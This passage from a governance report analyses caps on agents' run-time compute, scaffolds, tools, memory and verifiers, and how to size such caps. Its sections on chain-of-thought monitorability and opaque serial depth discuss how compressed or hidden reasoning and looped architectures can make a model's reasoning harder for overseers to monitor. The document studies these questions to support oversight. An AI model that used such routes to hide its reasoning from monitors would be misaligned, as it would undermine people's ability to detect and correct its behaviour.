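- The specialised version organised the agent's records by level and attempt, and required it to keep a written description of how the game worked.

Each cell shows the score, followed in brackets by the cost in millions of "cost tokens". This unit counts each output token as one and each input token as a fraction of one, roughly in line with their prices.

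| Network and reasoning setting | Plain | Stop and report | With scripted restarts | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

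In every row, the score and the cost rise together. With GPT-5.5 on its high setting, the specialised scaffold nearly doubled the score but cost almost seven times as much. On the extra-high setting, shown in the second row, the same network achieved most of that gain with the plain scaffold, scoring 50.5 at about a quarter of the specialised version's cost. A tester who compared only the two ends of the first row would credit the scaffold with an improvement that longer reasoning could mostly have provided.

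The scaffold's design may still matter. On the extra-high setting, the specialised version scored 20.6 points more than the plain one, though again at a much higher cost. Rodionov notes that the experiments don't separate the effect of better use of information from that of additional computation. Better performance can also increase spending, because an agent that gets further in a game has more levels to work on.

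Extra computation doesn't always raise scores. In a second test, Rodionov gave agents seven tutorial mazes before the scored one. For the plain agent with GPT-5.5 on its high setting, the tutorials raised the total from 14.1 to 21.7 million cost tokens and lowered the score from 50.9 to 46.7. On Terminal-Bench, the instruction to stop and report changed scores by between −1.5 and +2.3 points, with little change in cost tokens.

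In Starace's GAIA results, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and 4,800 output tokens per attempt at Level 2. The three-role scaffold averaged 8.8 calls and 3,100 tokens, and the plan-first scaffold averaged 6.4 calls and 2,900 tokens, although both usually scored higher than ReAct. A better scaffold can therefore also use less computation, at least by these measures, and a limit on tool calls would have restricted ReAct, the weakest scaffold, the most.

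The best remedy is to choose several compute budgets in advance and run every scaffold at each one. A simple scaffold that finishes early should be allowed to use the rest of its budget on longer reasoning or further attempts. The tester can then plot score against compute. If two scaffolds follow the same curve, the apparent advantage of one came from using more compute. If one scores higher at every budget, its design adds something that a cap on run-time compute wouldn't remove.

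### The elicitation gap

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test showed and what the same network can do with a better scaffold.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, early 2025) shows how large a scaffold's contribution can be. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same network solved 62.2%. A regulator who had seen only the first result would have missed nearly half of the problems the network could already solve with a better scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues note that the top scaffolds often use more run-time compute and include instructions written for the benchmark, so not all of the 29-point difference would carry over to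 other work.

Because of the gap, the best score in any test is a lower bound. Trying another scaffold can raise the best score found so far but can't lower it. The measured contribution of scaffolding is also a lower bound. In the invented example, the scaffold adds 30 points to the new network. If somebody later writes a scaffold that raises the score from 70 to 80, scaffolding adds 40 points to a network with the same weights.

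According to Starace, METR's paper on time horizons describes its results as reasonable lower bounds and says that better elicitation can make a very large difference. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others. Unequal effort can distort comparisons between networks, because a network that got less attention may be able to do more than its results show.

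The lower bound holds only if the score is sound, and three things can make it too high. First, if a tester tries 50 scaffolds and reports the best result, that result may be due to luck. Running the winning scaffold again on new tasks corrects for this. Second, the scaffold may contain some of the answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that one of the official scaffolds for its customer-service benchmark loads examples that overlap with the test questions. Third, a scaffold's contribution looks too large if the tester made little effort to get good results without it, for example by giving the network alone a badly written prompt.

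Testers can narrow the elicitation gap by automating the search for better scaffolds. In the main experiment of *ReCreate*, Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 study an agent's successes and failures on about 20 practice tasks in each area and rewrite its scaffold. The agent ran on GPT-5 mini, a much smaller network. Across 13 sets of tasks in programming, data science, mathematics and digital assistance, the agent averaged 66.2%, compared with 60.1% for the best human-designed scaffold tested. Anyone with access to both networks could continue the search after an official test.

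## Choosing which parts to cap and in what unit

A part can matter a great deal to an aggregate's score and still be a poor thing to cap. Taking away a battery-calibration agent's memory made its error almost ten times as large, but a rule against memory stores would achieve little if the agent could keep the same notes in a user's files. Four tests help to sort the parts:

- **Capability.** How much does the part add to the best aggregate that anyone has built with it?
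- **Replacement.** Once a rule caps the part, how easily can another part do its work?
- **Counting.** Can an outsider count it, in a unit that developers can't redefine?
- **Harmless use.** What ordinary work would the cap stop?

No part does well on all four. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence in this section and the earlier ones.

| Part | Capability it adds | Replacement once capped | Counting | Harmless use a cap would stop | Most suitable unit |
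|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought length | High on problems with many dependent steps | Easy: more calls, a stronger network, or reasoning that leaves no text | Easy for the operator | Long proofs and careful checking, in text people can read | Sequential steps, counted together with the loop |
| Loop steps | High on long tasks | Easy: longer chains of thought, or a restart from saved notes | Easy for the operator | Slow routine work, such as watching a mailbox | Sequential steps |
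| Parallel copies | High with a good verifier, otherwise modest | Possible but slow: attempts one after another | Fairly easy for one operator, hard across several | Serving many customers at once | Copies per task, or operations per second |
| Stored memory | High on long tasks | Very easy: any file or web page | Easy, but size is a poor guide to value | Most work that lasts longer than one session | Bytes kept, for memory that people can't read |
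| Verifiers | High with repeated attempts | Often easy: trial and error on the real target | Hard | Software tests and safety checks | None; cap the attempts |
| Ordinary tools | Anything from nothing to the whole result | A code interpreter can replace many of them | By kind only | Arithmetic, search, record-keeping | List of permitted tools |
| Tools that are strong AI systems | Up to everything the tool can do | Fairly easy: another provider | Possible if the provider reports its computation | Translation, summaries, second opinions | Operations per output, added to the caller's |
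| The scaffold's own code | Sometimes more than a change of network | Very easy: rewrite it | Lines are countable but meaningless | Ordinary software | None; test the aggregate |

### Chains of thought and loops

One cap has to cover both chains of thought and loops, because a scaffold can turn either into the other. A suitable unit is the *sequential step*, a network pass that depends on the result of an earlier one. Suppose a planner writes 500 tokens, four copies then write 2,000 tokens each in parallel, and a final call combines their work in 1,000 tokens. Together they write 9,500 tokens, but the longest chain of dependent steps is 500 + 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,500.

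Operators can count the steps from their own logs. A developer could get around a cap on steps by building a network with more layers, which does more in each step. Multiplying the number of steps by the depth of one pass would correct for that, if everyone measures depth the same way.

It's harder to decide when the count should restart. An agent that saves its notes tonight and reads them tomorrow is continuing the same chain, so a cap that resets overnight hardly restricts it. But if the count never resets, an agent that checks a mailbox every hour and writes 100 tokens each time reaches 876,000 steps in a year without doing anything difficult. A limit on steps per day or operations per second avoids having to define where a task ends. Such a limit slows the total work without stopping it, which is useful for giving human supervisors time to react but much less useful for preventing a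 weapon design that would be just as dangerous a month later.

### Copies, attempts and verifiers

Parallel copies help most when each makes its own attempt and a verifier picks a good one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of success with a perfect verifier is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Under these assumptions, a network that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of solving it in 50 tries.

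Most verifiers make mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what happens when the scaffold submits one answer, chosen at random from those that a faulty verifier accepts. Let τ be the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts by mistake. A single attempt is right and accepted with probability *a* = τ*p*. It is accepted at all, rightly or wrongly, with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). After *k* attempts:

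chance of success = (*a* ÷ *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't depend on *k* and so sets a ceiling on the product. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The table applies the formula to *p* = 5% and a verifier that accepts every right answer.

| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Passes 1% of wrong answers | Passes 5% of wrong answers | Passes 20% of wrong answers |
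|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 33% | 19% |
| 50 | 92% | 80% | 51% | 21% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 84% | 51% | 21% |

Wrong answers are so common here that a verifier with a 5% error rate passes about as many wrong answers as right ones. Out of 100 attempts, about 5 are right, and the verifier passes those along with about 5 of the 95 wrong ones.

Real attempts aren't independent either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured success rate on each problem. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A different network tends to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding one. Sharing the attempts with a second small model,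 Gemma-7B, would have added 5 points if the two models' failures were independent, but it added 1.6.

Different verifiers can also make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, were marked correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one changed the success rate on MATH-500 by no more than 0.3 points, but it added 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with 64 attempts. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand and found that the gap between them persisted however many samples the model drew. False positives were also more common on harder benchmarks.

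A regulator can't certify a verifier once and rely on the result, because the verifier's error rate depends on the network it checks. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a stricter version. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o, because better networks write wrong programs that look more like right ones.

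These ceilings are less reassuring for the tasks that a capability bound is usually meant to prevent. The formula assumes that the scaffold submits one answer and learns nothing afterwards. Someone breaking into a computer quickly finds out whether an attempt worked, and can try again if it didn't. The target therefore acts as a nearly perfect verifier, and no rule can remove it. Capping verifiers would mostly deprive programmers of their tests, so it makes more sense to cap attempts. In the example with a perfect verifier, cutting the attempts from fifty to ten lowers the chance of success from 92% to 40%.

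A cap on copies should count only those working on the same task, because a company with a million customers may run thousands of copies at once without any of them working together. A user could get around this cap by making attempts one after another, which is slower but works as well as making them in parallel, or by dividing a task among five accounts. The cap must therefore be combined with a cap on operations per output and some way to link a user's accounts.

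Capping operations also changes which network is worth using. In one of Iyengar's tests, with a simulated verifier, the budget was too small for even one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model but allowed three from an 8-billion-parameter model, which solved 36% of the MATH problems. Developers under such a cap could recover part of the lost capability by using smaller networks and making more attempts.

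### Memory, code and tools

Bytes are a poor unit for limiting ordinary notes, because a file's size doesn't show how useful it is to an agent. A working password takes about 20 bytes, while a holiday video can take a billion. A byte limit makes more sense for memory made up of a network's internal numbers, because people can't read that memory and an agent can usually keep written notes instead.

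The length of a scaffold's code is just as uninformative, because Mini-SWE-Agent has a hundred lines and scores in the same range as systems a thousand times larger.

Tools show most clearly why one unit won't do for every part. A network that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, at the usual two operations per weight. Compare that with three common tools:

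- A calculator can multiply two 20-digit numbers in fewer than a thousand simple operations. A network that writes out the long multiplication in 500 tokens uses 10¹⁴ FLOP and may still get it wrong.
- A database can find one entry among a billion sorted ones in about 30 comparisons. The search takes 30 comparisons whether the entries are restaurants or hospital passwords.
- A chess engine that examines a million positions a second, at a thousand operations each, uses 10¹⁰ operations in ten seconds. That is a twentieth of what the network spends on one token, yet the engine chooses every move.

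Any operation limit high enough to let the network write a single word barely restricts these tools. A weather simulation, on the other hand, might use up the whole allowance without making the system as a whole any more dangerous.

For ordinary tools, a list of permitted kinds is therefore better than a count. But a list that permits a code interpreter in effect also permits every tool that the network can write for itself, such as a calculator or a simple chess engine. A list is most useful for tools that provide access to something outside the aggregate, such as a private database, a bank account or a laboratory robot, because the network cannot get that access by writing code.

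A tool that is itself a strong AI system needs an operation count as well as a place on the list. If a network below the limit can query one above it, the combined system has most of the stronger network's abilities. The caller's total should therefore include the computation used for each reply, which only the tool's provider can report. A person could still avoid the count by copying questions and answers by hand, but this would be too slow for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

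### Rival rules for what to count

Aguirre's rule counts every computation that could have changed the output, so developers gain nothing by moving the same computation from one part to another. The total is about right as a measure of computation, since networks do nearly all the computing in a modern agent, but it gives calculators, databases and chess engines almost no weight, however useful they are. An auditor would also need records from the owner of every service the agent used.

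Counting only calls to networks is much easier to audit, and for most agents the total would hardly differ. But the rule works badly when skill moves from the network into code. In one experiment by Qian and colleagues, a strong model wrote about a thousand lines of Python that answered practically every question without further help. The rule would count the model's calls once, when it wrote the program, but running the program would count as nothing, so anyone could run unlimited copies. The rule also needs a minimum network size, since some chess engines contain a small network.

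Restricting tools by kind covers what both counts miss, but the categories are loose. A web browser counts as one tool but gives access to millions of services. A shorter list also doesn't reliably make the overall system weaker, since Vercel's agent did better with fewer tools.

A regulator could also combine several measures in a single score. *Beyond Compute* (Watson, 2025) rates an AI system from 0 to 10 on 13 factors, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. Autonomy and emergent capabilities have weights of 11% each, run-time compute 9%, training compute 7%, and scaffolding and tool use 4%. The other factors include the quality of the training data, deceptiveness, and how freely other people can copy the system. The main strength of using so many factors is that a developer can't escape scrutiny by keeping one number low.

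But the weights are hard to defend. Raising scaffolding and tool use from 0 to 10 adds only 0.4 points to a ten-point score, whereas in the comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, a better scaffold raised one network's success rate on the same programming problems from 33% to 62%. A sum also leaves out interactions, so a system rated 10 for both autonomy and scaffolding and 0 for everything else would score just 1.5. Value alignment also counts towards the total, so a better-aligned system would score higher unless that factor's scale is reversed. Such a score could help a regulator choose which systems to inspect first, but it doesn't give an engineer a particular quantity to stay below.

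The remaining option is to set no resource cap and test the assembled system. A test covers everything that resource counts miss, including a clever prompt, a useful database and a strong chess engine, because all of these affect the result. The objection is that someone may write a better scaffold the next day and draw out capabilities that the test missed, a problem known as the elicitation gap. Developers can repeat the test whenever they change their own product, but they can't do that for systems that strangers build on published weights.

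Caps and tests work better together because a cap gives testers a largest case to test. If a rule limits the operations, steps and copies that an aggregate may use, testers can run their best scaffolds at the full allowance. Someone may later find a better scaffold, but it will have to work within resources that the testers have already tried.

### The case against capping readable reasoning

Capping chain-of-thought length might make AI systems less safe, because the chain-of-thought is the part of a network's reasoning that people can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, argues that overseers can search this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper calls this kind of monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their design decisions affect it.

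OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well chain-of-thought monitoring works, using 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. In some evaluations, the researchers changed something in a model's situation, and a second model, the monitor, had to judge whether the change had affected the first model's behaviour. Monitors that could read the chain-of-thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer chains were easier to monitor.

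OpenAI trained a series of models of different sizes. A small model that reasoned at length could come close to a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, it used more run-time compute, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A cap on chain length would stop developers from using the small model this way and would favour the larger model, whose reasoning is harder to follow.

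Developers could fit more reasoning into fewer words in several ways, such as training a network to write in a compressed style. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through this kind of compression. Further training that rewarded text informative about the model's eventual output made the reasoning easier to monitor again, so at least some of the damage is reversible.

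Stronger pretraining would also help a developer stay under the cap, because models with lower loss need to write down less. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adds that some architecture changes have the same effect. At the extreme, a network could pass its internal numbers back to itself and write no tokens. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that competition may push companies toward such designs even without a cap, if unreadable reasoning delivers similar performance at lower cost.

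Much of this objection is about the choice of unit. A cap in written tokens exempts hidden reasoning, but a cap in operations or sequential steps can count hidden steps the same way as written ones. Developers might still prefer hidden steps if each can carry more information than a word.

Readable reasoning also helps only when somebody reads it and wants to prevent the harm. A criminal running a published model on private computers has no reason to monitor it. The benefit may also be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Still, a separate cap on written reasoning gives up a safety method that works today in exchange for a limit that developers can evade. It would be better to count the text towards an overall limit on operations or steps than to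 cap its length.

### Limiting hidden reasoning instead

A regulator could limit the reasoning that people can't read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure for this, called *opaque serial depth*. It treats everything an AI system computes as one large circuit in which some points, such as written tokens, are readable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through a readable point. If several circuits compute the same function, the measure uses the shallowest one of reasonable size.

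Each gate in the circuit takes at most two numbers. Adding *n* numbers therefore takes ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ levels, since gates can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
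- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. By the same method, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest has a depth of at most 11,662. Each doubling of the text's length adds only 20 to the largest model's depth.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific test for what counts as readable. The developer must have first trained that part of the network to imitate material people can understand, such as text, code or images. It mustn't later add new symbols without a human meaning, or change the network so that it treats the old symbols as another kind of data. An inspector can apply this test before training starts, from the design and the training plan. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, internal width *d* and a text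 of *S* tokens, the depth is roughly:

*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, this gives a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Writing a longer chain-of-thought, saving text notes and sending written messages to other agents don't increase the depth, because each passes through readable text. If the same network took 1,000 steps by feeding its internal numbers back to itself, its depth would be about 6.9 million. Unreadable memory or messages also add to the depth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no useful bound for a system that can keep rewriting an unreadable memory. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, so even a rough limit could at first separate models that reason in text from those that feed their internal numbers back to themselves.

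Designs in between are harder. A *looped* transformer runs its data through the same layers several times before writing a token, so two full loops double the depth. In September 2026, Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* described the reaction to news that Astra worked this way. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

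In the forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, MBaert tested what Astra could do without written reasoning. The tasks it completed half the time were about four times as long as those of the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as those of GPT-4. MBaert concludes that depth as OpenAI measures it is a poor proxy for hidden reasoning.

This result is a serious problem for a limit on depth alone, though it doesn't prove depth is irrelevant. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra may be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, and better pretraining could account for some of the rest. Depth limits how many hidden steps a network can take in a row, but a better-trained network can do more in the same number of steps.

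The measure also depends on conventions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the smallest Gemma 3 model a depth of 4,490, but its 26 layers come to about 1,900 with the gates that Sheffield and colleagues allow. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both. They acknowledge that their definition overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro because of some long chains of operations that each take very little compute.

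Other cases depend on what people count as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it in up to 48 rounds, passing both words and internal numbers from each round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the model's depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate results count as readable, and many times as large if they don't.

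Low depth doesn't guarantee readable text either. Sheffield and colleagues define readability so that a chain-of-thought still counts as readable if ordinary training gradually turns it into gibberish, which they accept so that the measure can be used before training. A contributor to the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is reasoning in internal numbers instead of words) argues for commitments based on both architecture and measured monitorability, because tests of monitorability alone would overestimate safety.

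A limit on opaque depth wouldn't cap capability by itself, since a system with a shallow network could still reason in text for weeks, so it would have to accompany a limit on operations or steps. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a weaker measure, in which companies would regularly report the depth of their strongest models, including internal prototypes, and outside evaluators would verify the reports. The evaluators wouldn't have to see the designs, because interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough.

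## Working out the size of the cap

One way to set the size of a cap on operations or steps is to convert run-time compute into the training compute that would have had the same effect, then apply any existing limit on training. The alternative is to test a system with larger and larger run-time budgets and set the cap below the budget at which its score gets too high. Both methods count in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, because a million extra operations matter much less to a system that already has a billion than to one that has only a million.

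### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the *compute-equivalent gain*, which expresses the value of an added part as a multiple of training compute. They define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a network trained with compute *C*, without the added part.
2. Measure its performance with the part.
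3. Estimate the training compute *C′* that a network would need to reach the higher performance without the part.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from published papers instead of running experiments, so most of the figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, for example, is a network with 6.7 billion weights that can call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It did better than GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those questions the tools improved performance by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

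| Added part | Compute-equivalent gain | Run-time compute, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | More than 10 on programming | About 80 |
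| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |

The gains don't follow the run-time cost. The programming agent needed about 80 times the run-time compute, whereas Toolformer's tools needed no extra at all, so a cap on run-time compute would restrict the agent and miss the tools. (Toolformer did need some further training to learn to use them, about 0.1% of the original compute.)

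A gain also applies only to the tasks on which it was measured. In one case, combining carefully cleaned training data with a majority vote among many answers gave a gain of more than 6 times on two science benchmarks and more than 2,000 times on two mathematics benchmarks. A regulator worried about break-ins would need a gain measured on break-ins. Multiplying the gains of several parts together isn't safe either, because the gains from parts that work in similar ways may overlap. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of capability currently considered hazardous.

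The most useful newer estimate is for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) fitted a curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the answer was about nine times as much. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. In a wider comparison, about one benchmark in ten showed essentially no improvement.

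That gain includes both reasoning training and longer reasoning at run time. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended reasoning mode and found that the training and the longer reasoning contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, splitting a factor of 10 evenly gives each a factor of about 3.2. The estimate is very rough, partly because Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from its predecessor only in its added reasoning training.

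### How much run-time compute replaces training

To set a cap, a regulator also needs to know how much run-time compute produces a given gain. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimated this in 2023 from techniques such as searching through moves in a board game, sampling many answers and writing out a chain-of-thought.

| Kind of task | Extra run-time compute | Training compute it replaces |
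|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts or very specific skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve reasoning in sequence or that break into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Epoch AI had seen the last rate only in programming and formal mathematics. Breaking into a computer may belong in the same row, since the target's response shows whether an attempt worked. However, failed attempts can also alert the defenders.

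*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides a newer estimate. Ruiloba Portilla worked on a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute whose governance team wants to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and examined whether extra run-time compute would defeat such a limit. The paper estimates that making up for one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more run-time compute. The example behind this figure suggests a slightly smaller increase. To reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, which is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

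Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (early 2025) used a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of run-time compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. The Claude comparison suggests that run-time compute is worth less than this, since extended reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens for a gain of about 3.2.

Suppose a limit forbids any system equivalent to a network trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer has a network trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column of this table shows how far the developer could raise run-time compute before the system reached the limit.

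| Estimate | Orders of run-time compute per order of training compute | Permitted multiple of normal run-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, most language tasks | 1 to 2 | 10 to 100 |
| Epoch AI, tasks with cheap checking | 1.25 to 2 | 18 to 100 |
| Ord | 1.43 | 27 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 1.4 | 25 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 1.16 | 14 |
| Calculated from Epoch AI's Claude comparison | 2 to 2.6 | 100 to 400 |

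The estimates agree better than one might expect, but a cap of 10 times normal compute is still very different from a cap of 400 times. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Ord relied partly on Epoch AI's earlier work.

Developers can change the exchange rate too. The standard recipe is to train a network on about 20 tokens of text per weight. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined what developers should do if they know that users will sample many answers and need only one to be right. With 140 billion operations per token, a user can run a network with 70 billion weights once or one with 7 billion weights ten times. The paper's calculations favour a much smaller network trained on far more text, and small networks that the researchers trained this way did better than the standard ones.

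Developers who knew about a run-time cap in advance could therefore train for it and would get more from each permitted operation than tests of existing networks suggest. The size of this gain is uncertain for large networks, because every network in the experiments had fewer than a billion weights.

### Adding run-time compute to the training total

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, turn the exchange rate into a rule. If a developer uses more run-time compute than is optimal for a network of that size, the regulator estimates how much training compute the excess replaces and adds it to the training total. The regulator adds orders of magnitude, not operations. Adding 10¹⁵ operations to 10²⁴ would make no visible difference, but adding two orders of magnitude turns 10²⁴ into 10²⁶:

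log₁₀(counted compute) = log₁₀(training compute) + *r* × *e*

Here *e* is the excess run-time compute in orders of magnitude, and *r* is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that each order of magnitude of excess run-time compute replaces.

In Pistillo and Villalobos's example, a network took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and its optimal run-time compute is about 10¹¹ FLOP, but the developer uses 10¹⁵. They treat the excess as three orders of magnitude, equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute. This brings the total to 10²⁶ FLOP, above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

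However, 10¹⁵ is 10,000 times 10¹¹, so the excess is four orders of magnitude, not three. An earlier passage in the paper correctly puts 10¹⁴ three orders above 10¹¹. The error doesn't change the conclusion. Pistillo and Villalobos expect most abilities to level off after two or three orders, so the fourth would add little and the total would stay near 10²⁶. In mathematics and programming, where five or six orders replace three or four, an excess of four orders would replace between 2 and 3.2 orders, for a total of up to 1.6 × 10²⁷.

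The baseline causes a much bigger problem. The paper describes 10¹¹ FLOP as the cost of a *request*, but it's roughly the cost of a single token. A network uses about two operations per weight for each token it writes, while training uses about six per weight for each token of text. With 20 tokens of text per weight, training a network of *N* weights takes 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² operations. If training uses 10²⁴ FLOP, *N* is about 91 billion, and each token costs about 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP at run time.

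Whether this network crosses the European threshold depends on the baseline. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would take 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, more than three orders of magnitude above the 10¹¹ baseline, so if the rule is applied literally, even a plain answer with no reasoning would push the network over the threshold. If the baseline is the 1,000-token answer instead, 10¹⁵ FLOP is only 5.5 times the normal amount, or 0.74 orders of magnitude more. At Ord's rate, that replaces a 3.3-fold increase in training compute, which brings the total to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold.

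A usable version of the rule has to define the baseline, for instance as the average number of operations the network needs to answer a fixed set of questions directly. It also has to stop adding once more run-time compute brings no further gains. Pistillo and Villalobos, who call their example purely illustrative, also point out that in mathematics and programming, run-time compute can make up for so much training that a regulator would have to watch much smaller networks too. Hundreds of networks took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, and even more took over 10²².

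Ord's more basic objection is that a threshold including run-time compute depends on how someone uses a model, whereas a training threshold picks out dangerous models. The same weights could then be legal in one company's product and illegal in another's. This is awkward for a rule about releasing weights, but much less so for a cap on operators, who decide how much compute each task gets.

### Reading the cap off a measured curve

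Testers can avoid the conversion by measuring the dangerous ability directly at several run-time budgets. In an invented example, a system scores 40 at its base run-time compute and gains 8 points with every tenfold increase. The regulator will tolerate a score of 60, but keeps a margin of 8 points in case somebody later writes a better scaffold.

The system may therefore score 60 − 8 = 52 in the test, which is 12 points above its base score. At 8 points per tenfold increase, those 12 points take 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 orders of magnitude. The cap is 10^1.5, or about 32 times base compute. In general:

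cap = base compute × 10^((tolerated score − margin − base score) ÷ slope)

Because the slope is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. If the slope is 6 points instead of 8, the cap rises to 100 times base compute. If it is 10 points, the cap falls to 16 times. The margin matters just as much:

| Slope, in points per tenfold increase | Margin of 4 points | Margin of 8 points | Margin of 12 points |
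|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 464 times base | 100 times | 22 times |
| 8 | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 10 | 40 times | 16 times | 6 times |

The largest and smallest caps differ by a factor of more than 70, although none of these slopes or margins is unreasonable. A score of 40 on 100 independent tasks has a standard error of about 5 points from sampling alone, which is enough to change the cap by a factor of 4 at a slope of 8. A regulator needs several hundred tasks to set a cap accurate to within a factor of two, and with fewer tasks should use the cautious end of the range.

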